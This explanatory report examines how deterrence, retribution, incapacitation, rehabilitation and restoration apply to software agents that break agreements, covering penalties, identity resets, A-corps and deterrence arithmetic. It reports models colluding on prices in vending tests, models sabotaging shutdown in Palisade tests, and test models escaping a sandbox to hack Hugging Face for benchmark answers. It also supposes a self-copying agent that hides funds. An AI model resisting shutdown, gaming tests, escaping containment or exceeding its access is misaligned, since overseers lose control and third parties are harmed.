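# How the five justifications for punishment apply to software agents that break agreements

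## Broken agreements between software agents and the five justifications for punishment

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal and can make agreements with others. Some software agents follow rules that a programmer wrote in advance. Others, called language-model agents, use a large language model to make decisions. Both kinds trade, divide work and make promises to one another, and sometimes an agent breaks a promise. The designers of the marketplace or other system where the agents interact must then decide what happens to that agent.

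Philosophers and lawyers have debated for centuries, mostly in connection with crime, why people who break rules should be punished. They have arrived at five main justifications: deterrence, retribution, incapacitation, rehabilitation and restoration. All five were developed for human offenders. Unlike most people, a software agent may not be affected by losing money, and it may run in many places at once. The five justifications also lead to different penalties for the same broken agreement, so a designer has to know a penalty's purpose before choosing it.

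### A computing job that never gets done

Suppose a seller agent promises to run a computing job for a buyer agent for 50, paid in advance. The finished job is worth 70 to the buyer and costs the seller 30 to do. If the seller breaks the agreement by keeping the money and doing nothing, it gains the 30 it would have spent on the job. The buyer is 50 worse off than if it had made no deal, and 70 worse off than if the seller had done the job.

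| What happens | Seller | Buyer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seller does the job | +20 | +20 | +40 |
| Seller keeps the money and does nothing | +50 | −50 | 0 |

The buyer loses 70 so that the seller can gain 30. The missing 40 goes to nobody.

The seller's promise creates a commitment, an obligation that one agent owes to another under an agreement. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), a form that a program can store and check. The debtor is x, the creditor is y, G is the group within which they deal with each other, and p is the condition that has to come about. Here x is the seller, y the buyer, G the marketplace and p "the buyer has the finished job by the deadline". The formula includes the group because somebody has to hear disputes, and Singh gives the group that role, as a court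 of appeals.

A commitment can end or change hands without being fulfilled. The buyer can release the seller, the seller can cancel if the agreement and the marketplace rules allow it, or another agent can take over the commitment. So a seller that doesn't do a job hasn't necessarily broken the agreement, since the buyer may have stopped needing the job and released the seller. Singh holds that agents should generally be able to revoke commitments, because they need some room to change course, but not at will, because that would defeat the purpose of having commitments.

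A breach is a failure to bring about p, the condition a commitment requires, when no release or valid cancellation covers the failure. Singh evaluates p by the state of the world, not by any agent's state of mind. A seller that fails to run a job because its server burned down is therefore in breach, as is a seller that never intended to run it. The five justifications differ on whether the two sellers should be treated the same.

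Language-model agents already break agreements with one another in tests. Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year, during which they could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times (2026) reported that the models began coordinating prices and that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price, then soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, and broke 11 agreements, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts are not adjusted for how many agreements each model made.

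But the broken agreements in this case were truces in price competition, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, and at one point Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law. A marketplace that penalised the model for undercutting its partners would have been enforcing a cartel. A designer has to know that an agreement is worth enforcing, as the one for the computing job clearly is, before any of the five justifications can apply.

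The seller's owner is the person or firm that deploys it and for whom it acts. The developer, who built the underlying model, may be someone else. Many copies of that model can trade at once for different owners, each a separate running instance of the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The word "agent" has a narrower meaning in law, and the legal scholar Deborah DeMott denies that it covers such software at all. She regards the program as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, and as the legal agent of neither. *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026) welcomes her argument as "fresh, cold air". A marketplace can still write its own rules about accounts and deposits, and most of the computing literature on broken agreements concerns such rules.

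### Sanction, penalty and punishment

Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016), in *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, define a sanction as a reaction to the violation of a norm, or to compliance with it, whose main aim is to promote compliance. Sanctions therefore include rewards, such as a marketplace listing reliable sellers higher in its search results. A penalty is a sanction that makes the agent that broke the agreement, or its owner, worse off. One common penalty is the loss of a bond, or stake, which is money or other assets that an agent deposits in advance and loses if it breaks the agreement.

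Punishment is narrower still. Most philosophers start from a definition that Antony Flew and Stanley Benn worked out in the 1950s and that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart put into its best-known form. On Hart's version, punishment involves pain or something else people normally consider unpleasant, imposed on an actual or supposed offender for an offence against legal rules. Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally, under the authority of the legal system whose rules the offender broke.

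Hardly anything in an agent marketplace strictly meets these conditions, because the rules belong to a platform, not a state, and a script may debit the fine without human involvement. Hart called cases outside the central one "sub-standard or secondary". They include punishment for breaking the rules of a family or a school, punishment by people who are not officials, and punishment of one member of a group for what another member did. With software agents, these secondary cases become the ordinary ones. A workable definition keeps the core of Hart's: punishment is an intentionally burdensome penalty that an authority imposes, for a breach, on the party it holds responsible. The burden must be intentional because many burdens, such as a listing fee that every seller pays, are not meant to be burdensome and so are not punishments.

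Many philosophers would add censure to the definition of punishment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Permissibility of Punishment* traces this view to Joel Feinberg, who argued in 1965 that punishment expresses condemnation and that a parking ticket is only a penalty because it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) also describes punishment as intended to be "both burdensome and reprobative". By this standard, an automatic debit from a seller's account is only a penalty. The working definition above leaves censure out because including it would partly settle in advance whether anyone can punish a software agent.

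Hart also split the question of what justifies punishment into three: why have the practice at all, whom may the authority punish, and how much punishment should it impose? Penalties take effort to run and may scare off honest sellers, so the marketplace needs a reason to have them. It could penalize the seller's account, one copy of the model, every copy or the owner. In the example, three natural amounts for the penalty are the 30 that the seller gained, the 50 that the buyer paid and the 70 that the buyer lost compared with a finished job.

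The answers need not all come from one principle. A marketplace might use penalties to prevent breaches but, for fairness, impose them only on the party responsible. Philosophers call such combinations mixed theories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a question about the form of punishment, which theorists have studied less. That question deserves more attention when the offender is a program, because a program, unlike a person, can be restored from a backup.

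### The five justifications

Deterrence prevents breaches through the threat of a penalty. Special deterrence targets the agent that broke the agreement, while general deterrence targets other agents that might do the same. The strength of either depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the marketplace discovers a breach, proves it and collects the penalty. It also depends on whether the agent or its owner takes that chance into account.

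Retribution means penalising an offender because it deserves the penalty, in proportion to the wrong and regardless of later effects. A retributivist would see a reason to fine the seller even if the fine would change nobody's behaviour. Retribution is difficult to apply to software because deserving a penalty seems to require an offender that one can properly blame.

Incapacitation removes an agent's ability to commit further breaches, for instance by suspending its account. It is attractive for programs that may not respond to threats because it doesn't depend on persuading the agent. However, an owner can defeat it with an identity reset, abandoning the suspended account and bringing the agent back under a new name. Some philosophers cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy deny that incapacitation is a punitive aim at all. Their view is plausible, since a suspension protects buyers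 equally well even if the seller does not mind it.

Rehabilitation changes an agent's dispositions so that it no longer tends to break agreements. Like special deterrence, it tries to alter what the offender will choose next time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difference is that deterrence gives the offender a self-interested reason to behave, whereas rehabilitation changes its motives. Changing a person's motives is slow and uncertain, but people can at least rewrite a language model's instructions or retrain its weights.

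Restoration repairs the harm to the injured party and, in fuller versions, that party's relationship with the offender. Many of its supporters want it to replace punishment, so it fits poorly in a list of justifications for punishment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it mainly as a replacement, although surveys such as Rozenberg Quarterly's *Punishment And Purpose* treat restorative justice as a separate theory alongside retributivism and utilitarianism. In the example, a refund of 50 would return the buyer to its position before the deal but leave it 20 short of what it would have had if the seller had kept its promise.

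Deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation justify punishment by its future effects. Their defenders are usually consequentialists, who judge a practice by its results, so they must account for the drawbacks of punishment as well as its benefits, and they have no reason to impose more than prevention requires. Retribution is based on the past wrong and restoration on the past harm, though restoration also concerns the future when it tries to make the parties willing to deal with each other again.

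If the seller's owner permanently shuts the agent down the day after the breach, specific deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation no longer give a reason to take the bond, because there is no agent left to discourage, suspend or retrain. General deterrence might still give a reason if other sellers are watching, and restoration does as long as the money goes to the buyer. The retributive reason, whatever its strength, has not changed, although it is now unclear who would bear the penalty.

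### Making breach impossible, or reacting to it

All five justifications apply only if the seller was able to break its agreement. A designer can sometimes make violations impossible by having the system control what agents can do. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot called this regimentation in work from 1993 that Nardin and colleagues draw on. The alternative is regulation, where agents can violate a norm and the system responds when it detects a violation. Recent work often calls this "enforcement".

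Regimentation can work from outside or inside the agent. Naftaly Minsky distinguished interception, in which the system controls the messages an agent can send, from compilation, in which it controls the agent's internal states. Interception reduces the agents' autonomy, while compilation prevents owners from freely choosing the design of the agents they bring in. Regimentation also differs from incapacitation, which takes away an agent's options for a limited time.

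The obvious device in the running example is escrow, where the marketplace holds the buyer's 50 and pays the seller only when the finished job arrives. This prevents the seller from keeping the money without doing the job, but the seller can still fail to do it. The buyer then gets its 50 back but misses out on the 20 it would have gained from the job. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for AI agents that manage buildings, makes the same point about physical systems. When a norm concerns a state of the world, a designer can block a forbidden command but cannot guarantee that the state will comply with the norm. Escrow also needs some way to tell a finished job from a file of random numbers, which is the kind of detection problem that regimentation was supposed to remove.

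Designers have another reason to leave breach possible. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira (2009), in *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework*, point out that an agent may break one contract because a more important one conflicts with it. If the seller's machine can either run this job or prevent a failure at a hospital, most people would want it to be able to break its contract with the buyer and pay for doing so. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira's own system combines the two approaches by letting agents violate their commitments but regimenting the fine. Agents cannot escape the fine because the institution may have required each of them to place a deposit under its control on entering.

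For language-model agents, the balance has shifted towards regulation. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), older systems wrote norms in formal logic and used "guardian" agents to fine or exclude violators, while newer ones state norms in ordinary language and rely partly on the model to correct itself. Telling a model in its prompt to honour all agreements does not make violations impossible, as regimentation would, because the model can fail to follow the instruction, so someone still has to monitor it. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion among language-model firms in simulated markets, describes monitoring as a persistent bottleneck wherever agents come and go and much of what they do is hidden.

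One way to deal with broken agreements is to let the agents watch one another. In the simplest mechanism in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), any agent can report any other, the system removes every reported agent, and a removed agent earns nothing from then on. In the paper's settings, one agent's gain comes at the expense of others, so an agent can benefit from making a false report. The paper then describes more robust mechanisms.

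### How the question reached computing

Much early research on commitments between agents assumed that the agents would keep them. In 2005 Philippe Pasquier, Roberto Flores and Brahim Chaib-draa dropped that assumption and attached sanctions to commitments. They sorted sanctions by direction (reward or penalty), type (automatic, material, social or psychological) and style (whether the agent is aware of the sanction). In *An ontology of social control tools* (2006), they added a list of "punishment philosophies" and called sanctions and philosophies together "required ingredients" of any mechanism for getting agents to honour their commitments. Their sources were Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, the classic theorists of deterrence, and a criminology textbook. Other researchers drew on private law. In *Agreeing on Defeasible Commitments*, for example, Letia and Groza based agent commitments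 on the legal rules for forming and breaching contracts.

A decade later Nardin and colleagues surveyed this work alongside law, sociology and psychology. They complained that most existing systems fixed one kind of sanction at design time, with no option to choose another or impose none. In their example, three neighbours agree to pool their solar power because a broker pays $0.05 per kilowatt-hour for 1,000 kilowatt-hours or more a month and $0.02 for less. Mary skips the recommended servicing, her panel fails and everyone gets the lower price. The other two might advise her to have the panel serviced, ask her for compensation or warn people that she is unreliable. They might also do nothing, since she has always been conscientious.

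The paper classifies sanctions along six dimensions to describe such choices. The table applies these dimensions to two possible outcomes for the seller of the computing job.

| Dimension | Possible values | The marketplace fines the seller | The buyer privately warns other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | punishment, reward, incapacitation, guidance, enablement | punishment | punishment |
| Issuer | formal, informal | formal | informal |
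| Locus | self-directed, other-directed | other-directed | other-directed |
| Mode | direct, indirect | direct | indirect |
| Polarity | positive, negative | negative | negative |
| Discernability | noticeable, unnoticeable | noticeable | unnoticeable |

The last row matters in practice because a seller that loses customers without knowing why cannot easily connect the loss with the job it failed to do. A private warning therefore protects other buyers but teaches the seller little.

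The purposes do not match the five justifications one to one. "Punishment" in this typology means penalising an agent to prevent future violations, which is deterrence. Incapacitation is listed under the same name, and guidance, which means instructing an agent how to comply, covers part of rehabilitation. Reward and enablement (giving an agent the opportunity or the means to comply) have no counterpart among the five. Retribution and restoration are not among the purposes, although Nardin and colleagues describe retributive theory in their survey of law and count a request for compensation as a negative sanction. Retribution is missing because their definition requires a sanction to aim mainly at compliance, which excludes a penalty imposed purely because the offender deserves it. That seems a reason to broaden the definition, since a fine takes the same money from the seller whatever the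 motive.

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira use "retribution" for what philosophers would call restoration. They say it "aims at compensating the addressee of the violation", and they contrast it with deterrence, for which they design fines that adapt to the number of violations. In their example of retribution, a contract requires an agent that fails to deliver to return the payment with a 10% increase. Under that contract, the seller of the computing job would owe the buyer 55. The rest of this report uses "retribution" only in the philosophers' sense.

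Compensation and retributive punishment are easy to confuse because they can require the seller to pay the same amount. A payment of 70 to the buyer leaves the buyer exactly where a finished job would have. If the seller instead pays 70 to the marketplace, because the seller deserves to lose that much, the buyer is no better off than before. If another agent had done the job for free and also refunded the buyer's 50, the buyer would have no loss to compensate, but a retributivist could still hold that the seller deserved a penalty.

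## Who bears the penalty: the model, the running copy, the account or the owner

The marketplace has to collect the penalty from someone who is still there when it is imposed. This is rarely a problem with a human seller, because someone who breaks a promise on Monday can still be fined on Friday. But the software agent that sold the computing job may have stopped running on Monday night. The penalty would then have to fall on the model's weights, an account at the marketplace, the owner or the developer.

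### Five candidates

| Candidate | What a penalty could take | Did it choose to breach? | Does it last until the penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Their use, or the weights themselves | Only together with instructions and a situation | Yes |
| Running copy | Its remaining time, tools and task | Yes, as far as anything did | Often not |
| Account or credential | Balance, ratings, access | No | Until the owner abandons it |
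| Owner | Money, permission to deploy agents | Only if it ordered or knowingly allowed the breach | Usually |
| Developer | Money, permission to supply models | No, though it shaped the tendency | Usually |

A model's weights do nothing until somebody supplies instructions and a situation. They then determine how likely each possible output is, and under other instructions the same weights might never produce a breach. The weights own no money, so they cannot pay a fine. A marketplace could ban the model, but that would also burden owners whose agents run on it and have kept every agreement.

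A running copy combines the model's weights with particular instructions, memories and messages, so it is the best candidate for having chosen to break the agreement, but its boundaries are unclear. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* describes an agent as a "while loop", a script that keeps calling a language model, and notes that one script can call several models and many scripts can call the same one. If the seller used one model to plan its work and another to deal with the buyer, it is hard to say which model decided to keep the money. The marketplace could end the copy or cut off its tools, but neither penalty deprives the copy of much if it was about to finish anyway.

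An account makes no choices, but it is an attractive target for penalties because the marketplace controls everything in it: the balance, the ratings and the permission to trade. Losing these matters only if the owner, or the next agent to use the account, would have wanted them.

The owner has money and can change the agent's instructions. But it chose the breach only if it told the agent to cheat, or knew that the agent might cheat and let it go ahead. An owner that asked the agent to deal honestly is more like an employer whose employee has stolen from a customer. The employer may have to pay for the theft but did not commit it.

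The developer is even less directly involved in the broken agreement, but it may be the only party able to change the weights. If a model tends to break agreements whoever deploys it, fining each owner does not fix the cause. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that serious gaps in legal liability remain, especially for developers. A developer that has published its weights for download also cannot recall them.

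The running copy that chose to break the agreement is the least likely of the four to still exist when the penalty is imposed. The model, the account and the owner will still be there, but mostly they did not make the choice. Pearson calls this gap between what decides and what the law holds accountable "the incidence problem".

### One breach among a hundred copies

Suppose an owner runs a hundred copies of the seller, all with the same weights and instructions. Each takes one order at 50. Ninety-nine run their jobs and go on to new orders. The hundredth keeps the money without running its job, and ends when its task does. Would penalising the other ninety-nine be collective punishment, or punishment of the offender?

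There is something to the second answer. The copy that broke its agreement had no trait that the others lack. Language models usually pick their outputs partly at random, so the same weights and instructions might lead to a breach in one order out of a hundred. All hundred copies would then be following a single policy of occasionally cheating, and which of them happened to cheat would be luck. (At that rate, a hundred orders include at least one breach about 63% of the time.)

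When one of a hundred copies of a model breaks an agreement, the other ninety-nine may share the tendency that led to the breach, but they have delivered what their buyers paid for. A marketplace that penalises a copy for what it might have done to a different buyer could just as well penalise agents that have never traded. The copies also stop being identical once they start work, since each deals with its own buyer and builds up its own record. If each copy is an agent in its own right, penalising the ninety-nine is one of Hart's secondary cases, the punishment of some members of a group for what another member did.

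In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose counting agents by their goals. They imagine twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed for whatever either of them does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat the twins as two agents and punish Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's wrongs to keep her free, or hand over her own savings before a court can seize them. The law then has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

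By this test, the ninety-nine are the right target if every copy's goal is for the hundred sales together to make money, but not if each copy's goal is to complete its own sale. Philosophers call the second kind of goal indexical, meaning that it counts as achieved only if the agent itself achieves it.

The test shows where a penalty would have an effect, but not who is guilty. When a married couple shares a bank account, a speeding fine affects them both, even though only one of them was driving.

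There is little evidence about which kind of goal language models have. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, studied models that sabotaged attempts to shut them down. Models that already resisted did so more often when the prompt added that the machine held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. But the addition also made the shutdown sound more final, which might explain the change without any concern for copies.

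If the hundred copies are one offender, that offender committed one breach and gained 30 from it. A penalty of 30, split among the ninety-nine remaining copies, is about 0.30 each. A marketplace that fined each of them 30 would collect 2,970, which is hard to defend even if the copies are one offender, unless the marketplace suspects many breaches it did not catch.

In practice the copies have no money of their own, so it matters more who owns them. If one owner runs all hundred from one balance, a fine of 30 costs that owner 30 whichever copy the marketplace names. If a hundred owners run one copy each, fining the other ninety-nine is collective punishment, whether the copies count as one agent or many, because those owners had no part in the breach and no way to stop it. It is fairer to fine the account under which the breaching copy traded. The marketplace may still have good reason to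 inspect the other copies as a precaution, without accusing them of anything.

### Identity resets and the price of a new name

An agent can escape a fine on its account, or a suspension, by opening a new account under a new identity. Hadfield (2024), in *How to prevent millions of invisible law-free AI agents*, warned that an agent could "disappear" and "reconstitute" itself. Human sellers can do this too, but it is easier for software because an exact copy of the old seller can run the new account, keeping its skills without its record.

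*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick, models a large population whose members meet in random pairs and can cooperate or cheat. Anyone can freely come back under a new name, so nobody can tell a returning cheat from a real newcomer. If people trusted newcomers at once, a cheat could change its name after every deal and lose nothing. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by putting up with poor treatment until they have a record. Honest newcomers get this treatment too. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement in their model produces significantly more cooperation.

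The alternative is to charge for names. Suppose the marketplace catches every breach, closes the account and charges 35 for a new one. A seller that cheats gains 30 more than it would by doing the job, but then has to spend 35 to keep trading, so a seller that plans to stay does better by doing its jobs. The fee doesn't deter a seller that comes for one sale and cheats, because it collects 50 and leaves with 15. An honest seller that comes for one sale earns 20 and loses 15 overall. To stop the one-sale cheat, the marketplace would have to charge at least 50, and an honest seller would then need three jobs to earn its fee back. Friedman and Resnick also noted that fees let people trust newcomers but keep out those with little to gain from joining.

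Dues can work better here if the marketplace can check finished jobs. For a newcomer's first three jobs, it might pay 35 each instead of 50, and only on delivery. An honest newcomer still earns 5 a job. A cheat gets nothing until it has done three jobs properly. If it then cheats, it gains 30 but gives up 45 in earnings while it builds trust under a new name. But if distrustful buyers refuse newcomers altogether, each refused deal loses the buyer and seller a combined gain of 40.

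Friedman and Resnick also discussed free names that participants cannot replace, because a trusted intermediary gives each participant only one. For software, the intermediary would have to decide what counts as a participant. Naming each copy would be useless, because an owner could always get a new name by making another copy. Limiting each person or firm to one name would work, but the intermediary would have to find the owner.

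### Giving a group of agents a registered identity

*How to Count AIs* divides the identity problem in two. "Thin" identity links an agent's actions to a human who can be held responsible for them. "Thick" identity sorts agents into lasting units with coherent goals, so that legal consequences reach whatever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues think the law needs both, and they propose the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", to provide them.

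An A-corp is a company that humans own and AI agents run. It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its human owner registers it publicly and gives an AI manager a secret cryptographic key. The manager can then issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to view network settings but not change them, or to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with these agents checks their permissions against the registry, much as a browser checks a website's certificate. Whatever an agent does with a valid permission counts as the A-corp's act, and the A-corp cannot use the defense that a subordinate exceeded its orders. If the A-corp breaks a contract, a court can take its assets.

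Arbel and colleagues expect the agents in an A-corp to organize themselves, so nobody has to decide how many it contains. An agent needs money and computing power whatever its goals are, and a manager that shares control with agents whose goals differ from its own risks losing both. The manager therefore has reason to choose agents carefully and monitor them. An A-corp that chooses badly runs out of assets and closes, which is a second mechanism that they call selection. Its customers may then be left unpaid.

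If the hundred sellers belonged to one A-corp, it would pay for the breach. That would help deter breaches because the A-corp has a lasting manager with something to lose, who would have a reason to check the remaining copies or narrow their permissions. Those ninety-nine copies would bear the cost only through a smaller shared budget, much as the staff of a fined company do. The copy that kept the money would still escape punishment because it had already ended.

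Arbel and colleagues answer the objection that fines work on people because people feel fear and frustration, which software may not. They reply that a fine only has to get in the way of an agent's goal, and that the agent only has to act accordingly. Experiments can test whether agents behave this way.

Another objection is that a badly motivated AI might behave well until it was rich enough to stop, and A-corps would give it a lawful way to get rich. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would gather resources anyway, in less visible ways, that courts can confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would have reason to defend a legal order they profit from. The point about visibility is a good one, but confiscation is less reassuring because it assumes that the courts will still be stronger than the A-corp. A further worry is that A-corps will end up with much of the economy.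 Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits of automation will go to someone regardless, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

An owner might also register a separate A-corp for each copy and let the guilty one fail. Arbel and colleagues think the cost of registering and funding each A-corp, and the nuisance of running so many, would discourage this. That protection depends on how much capital the law requires, and a high requirement would shut out small honest owners. They also favour limited liability, under which an owner normally loses only what it has put into the A-corp. Courts could still hold owners liable if they put in too little, used the A-corp to hide fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves.

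### Penalties only for people and firms

Many lawyers would not penalize software at all. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) would keep the current rule that an AI system is property and can't be sued. They want courts to examine what the system was pursuing, what it could predict and what safeguards it had, and to use the findings as evidence about the people who built, deployed and used it.

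Mukherjee and Chang's example shows why that evidence is needed. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user gave a lawful instruction and knew nothing of the copying, and the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool. The agents' independence therefore protects everyone a court could penalise. Mukherjee and Chang also warn that blame may fall on whichever human was nearest, however little control that person had.

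Hadfield doubts that courts will go far enough in holding owners responsible, since courts seldom penalise people for things they could not have foreseen or prevented. This is less of a problem for broken agreements than for accidents, because common-law courts generally award damages for breach of contract without asking whether anyone was at fault. An owner bound by its agent's promise therefore owes the buyer damages for the undelivered job, even if the owner did not foresee the breach.

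Arbel and colleagues object that owners cannot watch everything their agents do. They compare holding only the owner liable to holding only Wal-Mart liable when one of its employees goes on a murderous rampage. But an employee, unlike a short-lived copy, lives on to face trial and knows it. The solution Arbel and colleagues propose also penalises a company.

Mukherjee and Chang mention the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage. Under Roman law, the slave could trade despite not being a legal person. If a deal went wrong, the master was liable up to the value of the fund, or for the whole amount if he had ordered the deal. An A-corp with limited liability divides responsibility in much the same way.

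### A reachable owner: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on a benchmark, with their usual refusals reduced. According to OpenAI (2026), the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test answers, so they broke into its servers and took solutions from its database. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported a finding by METR, a research institute, that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company over six days. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted one of the models, an internal prototype, and restricted researchers' access to it.

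California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singled the company out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

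The incident was a break-in, not a broken agreement, but it raised the same question of who answers for an agent. California did not have to work out what each of the 700 agents had chosen. It also did not have to choose between the owner and the developer, because OpenAI was both.

### Agents with no reachable owner

*The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) argues that California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI. Lopez, who runs the AI Rights Institute, contrasts them with an imaginary agent called Lucy, which moves money into a wallet that only it controls and copies itself onto a rented server. Lopez says nobody has yet documented such a system, but no current technology would prevent one.

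An agent can lose its owner in more ordinary ways. Pearson calls an agent "untethered" when nobody can practically trace its actions to a person or institution that can answer for them. Its owner may have died, or live in a country beyond the reach of the courts. A chain of agents may have grown so long that nobody can connect the last one to whoever started the first.

An owner that is easy to find may still be unable to pay the fine. If the seller's owner has only 10 left when a fine of 70 arrives, the owner pays only 10 and the breach is still profitable. Pearson cites the legal economist Steven Shavell, who called this the judgment-proof problem. Liability deters people only up to the value of what a court can seize. Pearson suggests that telling a ten-year-old a mistake will cost $10 million may have no more effect than telling the child it will cost $10,000.

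A-corps do not solve this by themselves, since each needs an identifiable human owner. Pearson considers letting untethered agents register and hold assets without one. In 2026, when President Javier Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and run their own companies, the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to lock up. Registered assets would partly meet this objection by giving the agent money to lose. However, an agent that must show capital before it can register has to make or borrow that money first, outside the system meant to supervise it.

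The law could require firms that rent out computing power to refuse unregistered agents. Pearson quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, which authorities presume to be unlawful. Pearson admits that this requirement would mainly catch agents that were already fairly law-abiding, because the rest could use stolen credentials, private hardware or a person paid to open an account for them. A simpler option is for a marketplace to take a deposit before the first sale, so that it can at least compensate the buyer without finding the owner.

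## Deterrence: how large a penalty must be

If a marketplace takes a deposit before the first sale to deter breaches, how large the deposit must be depends on what an agent gains by breaking its agreement and how likely the marketplace is to catch it.

### From Beccaria to Becker

Cesare Beccaria, an Italian jurist, argued in *On Crimes and Punishments* (1764) that the harm a punishment does to the offender needs to be only slightly greater than the gain from the crime, and that anything beyond this is tyrannical. He also thought that a mild but certain punishment deters better than a terrible one that offenders hope to escape. In 1789 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham turned such ideas into rules, under which the punishment must outweigh the profit of the offence and grow as it becomes less certain.

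The economist Gary Becker gave the theory of deterrence its modern form in 1968. As Gans and Holden (2026) summarise his result in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a penalty deters misconduct when the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it) exceeds the gain, so an authority that raises the penalty can inspect less often.

The condition is easy to derive for the computing job. A seller that does the job earns 20. A seller that keeps the money and does nothing earns 50, but pays a penalty F if the marketplace detects the breach, which happens with probability p. On average the cheat ends up with 50 − pF. It would have done better to be honest if 50 − pF is less than 20, or in other words if

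p × F > 30.

The seller saves 30 by not doing the job, so the penalty must exceed 30/p.

| Detection probability | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30 |
| 50% | 60 |
| 30% | 100 |
| 10% | 300 |
| 1% | 3,000 |

A bond of 100 therefore deters this seller only if detection is likelier than 30%.

Checking jobs costs money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, so a marketplace can save money by checking only one job in ten and fining cheats a little over 300. With people, this works only up to the point where the fine exceeds what the offender owns. Gans and Holden point out that a company training its own agent doesn't face this limit, because it writes the training objective and can make the penalty in it as large as it likes. But a marketplace doesn't train the agents that visit it, so it can take only what they or their owners have deposited.

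The figures in the table are for a cheat that keeps its 30 and pays the penalty on top. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a scheme for penalising false reports in supply chains, also covers a cheat that must give up its gain when detected. The extra penalty then needs to exceed 30 at a detection probability of one half, and 270 at one tenth. In both cases the seller's total payment must exceed the same amount, 60 or 300. A marketplace that makes the seller refund the buyer's 50 can therefore count the refund towards that total.

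The condition gives a minimum, but there is a case for a larger fine. Suppose a second seller receives a better offer for its machine, so that breaking the agreement is worth 40 to it instead of 30. A fine of 35 would not stop it, and the buyer would still lose 70. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira cite an argument from legal economics that the fine should equal the harm when detection is certain. With a fine of 70, a seller breaks its agreement only when it gains more than the buyer loses, which might happen if the machine could prevent a failure at a hospital. The same argument supports a fine of 140 if the marketplace catches only half of all breaches.

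### Penalising honest sellers by mistake

Real detection systems also accuse honest agents, for instance when a finished file gets corrupted on its way to the buyer. The discussion so far has assumed that only cheats are penalized. *BE-CTDE* (2026) deals with this problem in a scheme where agents that learn together each post a stake and lose it if an anomaly detector flags them. Deterrence in that scheme depends on how much cheating increases an agent's chance of losing its stake.

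If q is the chance that the marketplace wrongly penalises an honest seller, the condition for the computing job becomes (p − q) × F > 30. If the marketplace catches half of all cheats and wrongly penalises one honest seller in ten, the penalty has to exceed 75 instead of 60. With a penalty of 75, an honest seller loses an average of 7.50 of the 20 it earns on each job to wrongful penalties.

If three in ten honest sellers were wrongly penalised, the penalty would have to exceed 150. Honest sellers would then lose an average of 45 a job to penalties and stop trading. A larger penalty would only increase their losses. At a detection probability of one half, the highest error rate honest sellers can bear is 20%, because the penalty must then exceed 100 and the average honest seller loses everything it earns. More accurate detection is better for honest sellers than a larger penalty, even if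 it costs the marketplace more.

### Fines that adjust themselves

The operator of a marketplace may not know how much a breach is worth to each agent or how strongly a fine would deter it. Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira designed a system that finds the right fine by trial and error.

They represent each contract as a commitment tree. Every node is an obligation, with one branch for when the agent fulfils it and another for when it doesn't. For the computing job, the first node would be the buyer's obligation to pay 50. If the buyer pays, the next node is the seller's obligation to deliver the job. If the seller fails to deliver, the next node is its obligation to return the money. Each node also carries a fine, initially zero, for violating its obligation.

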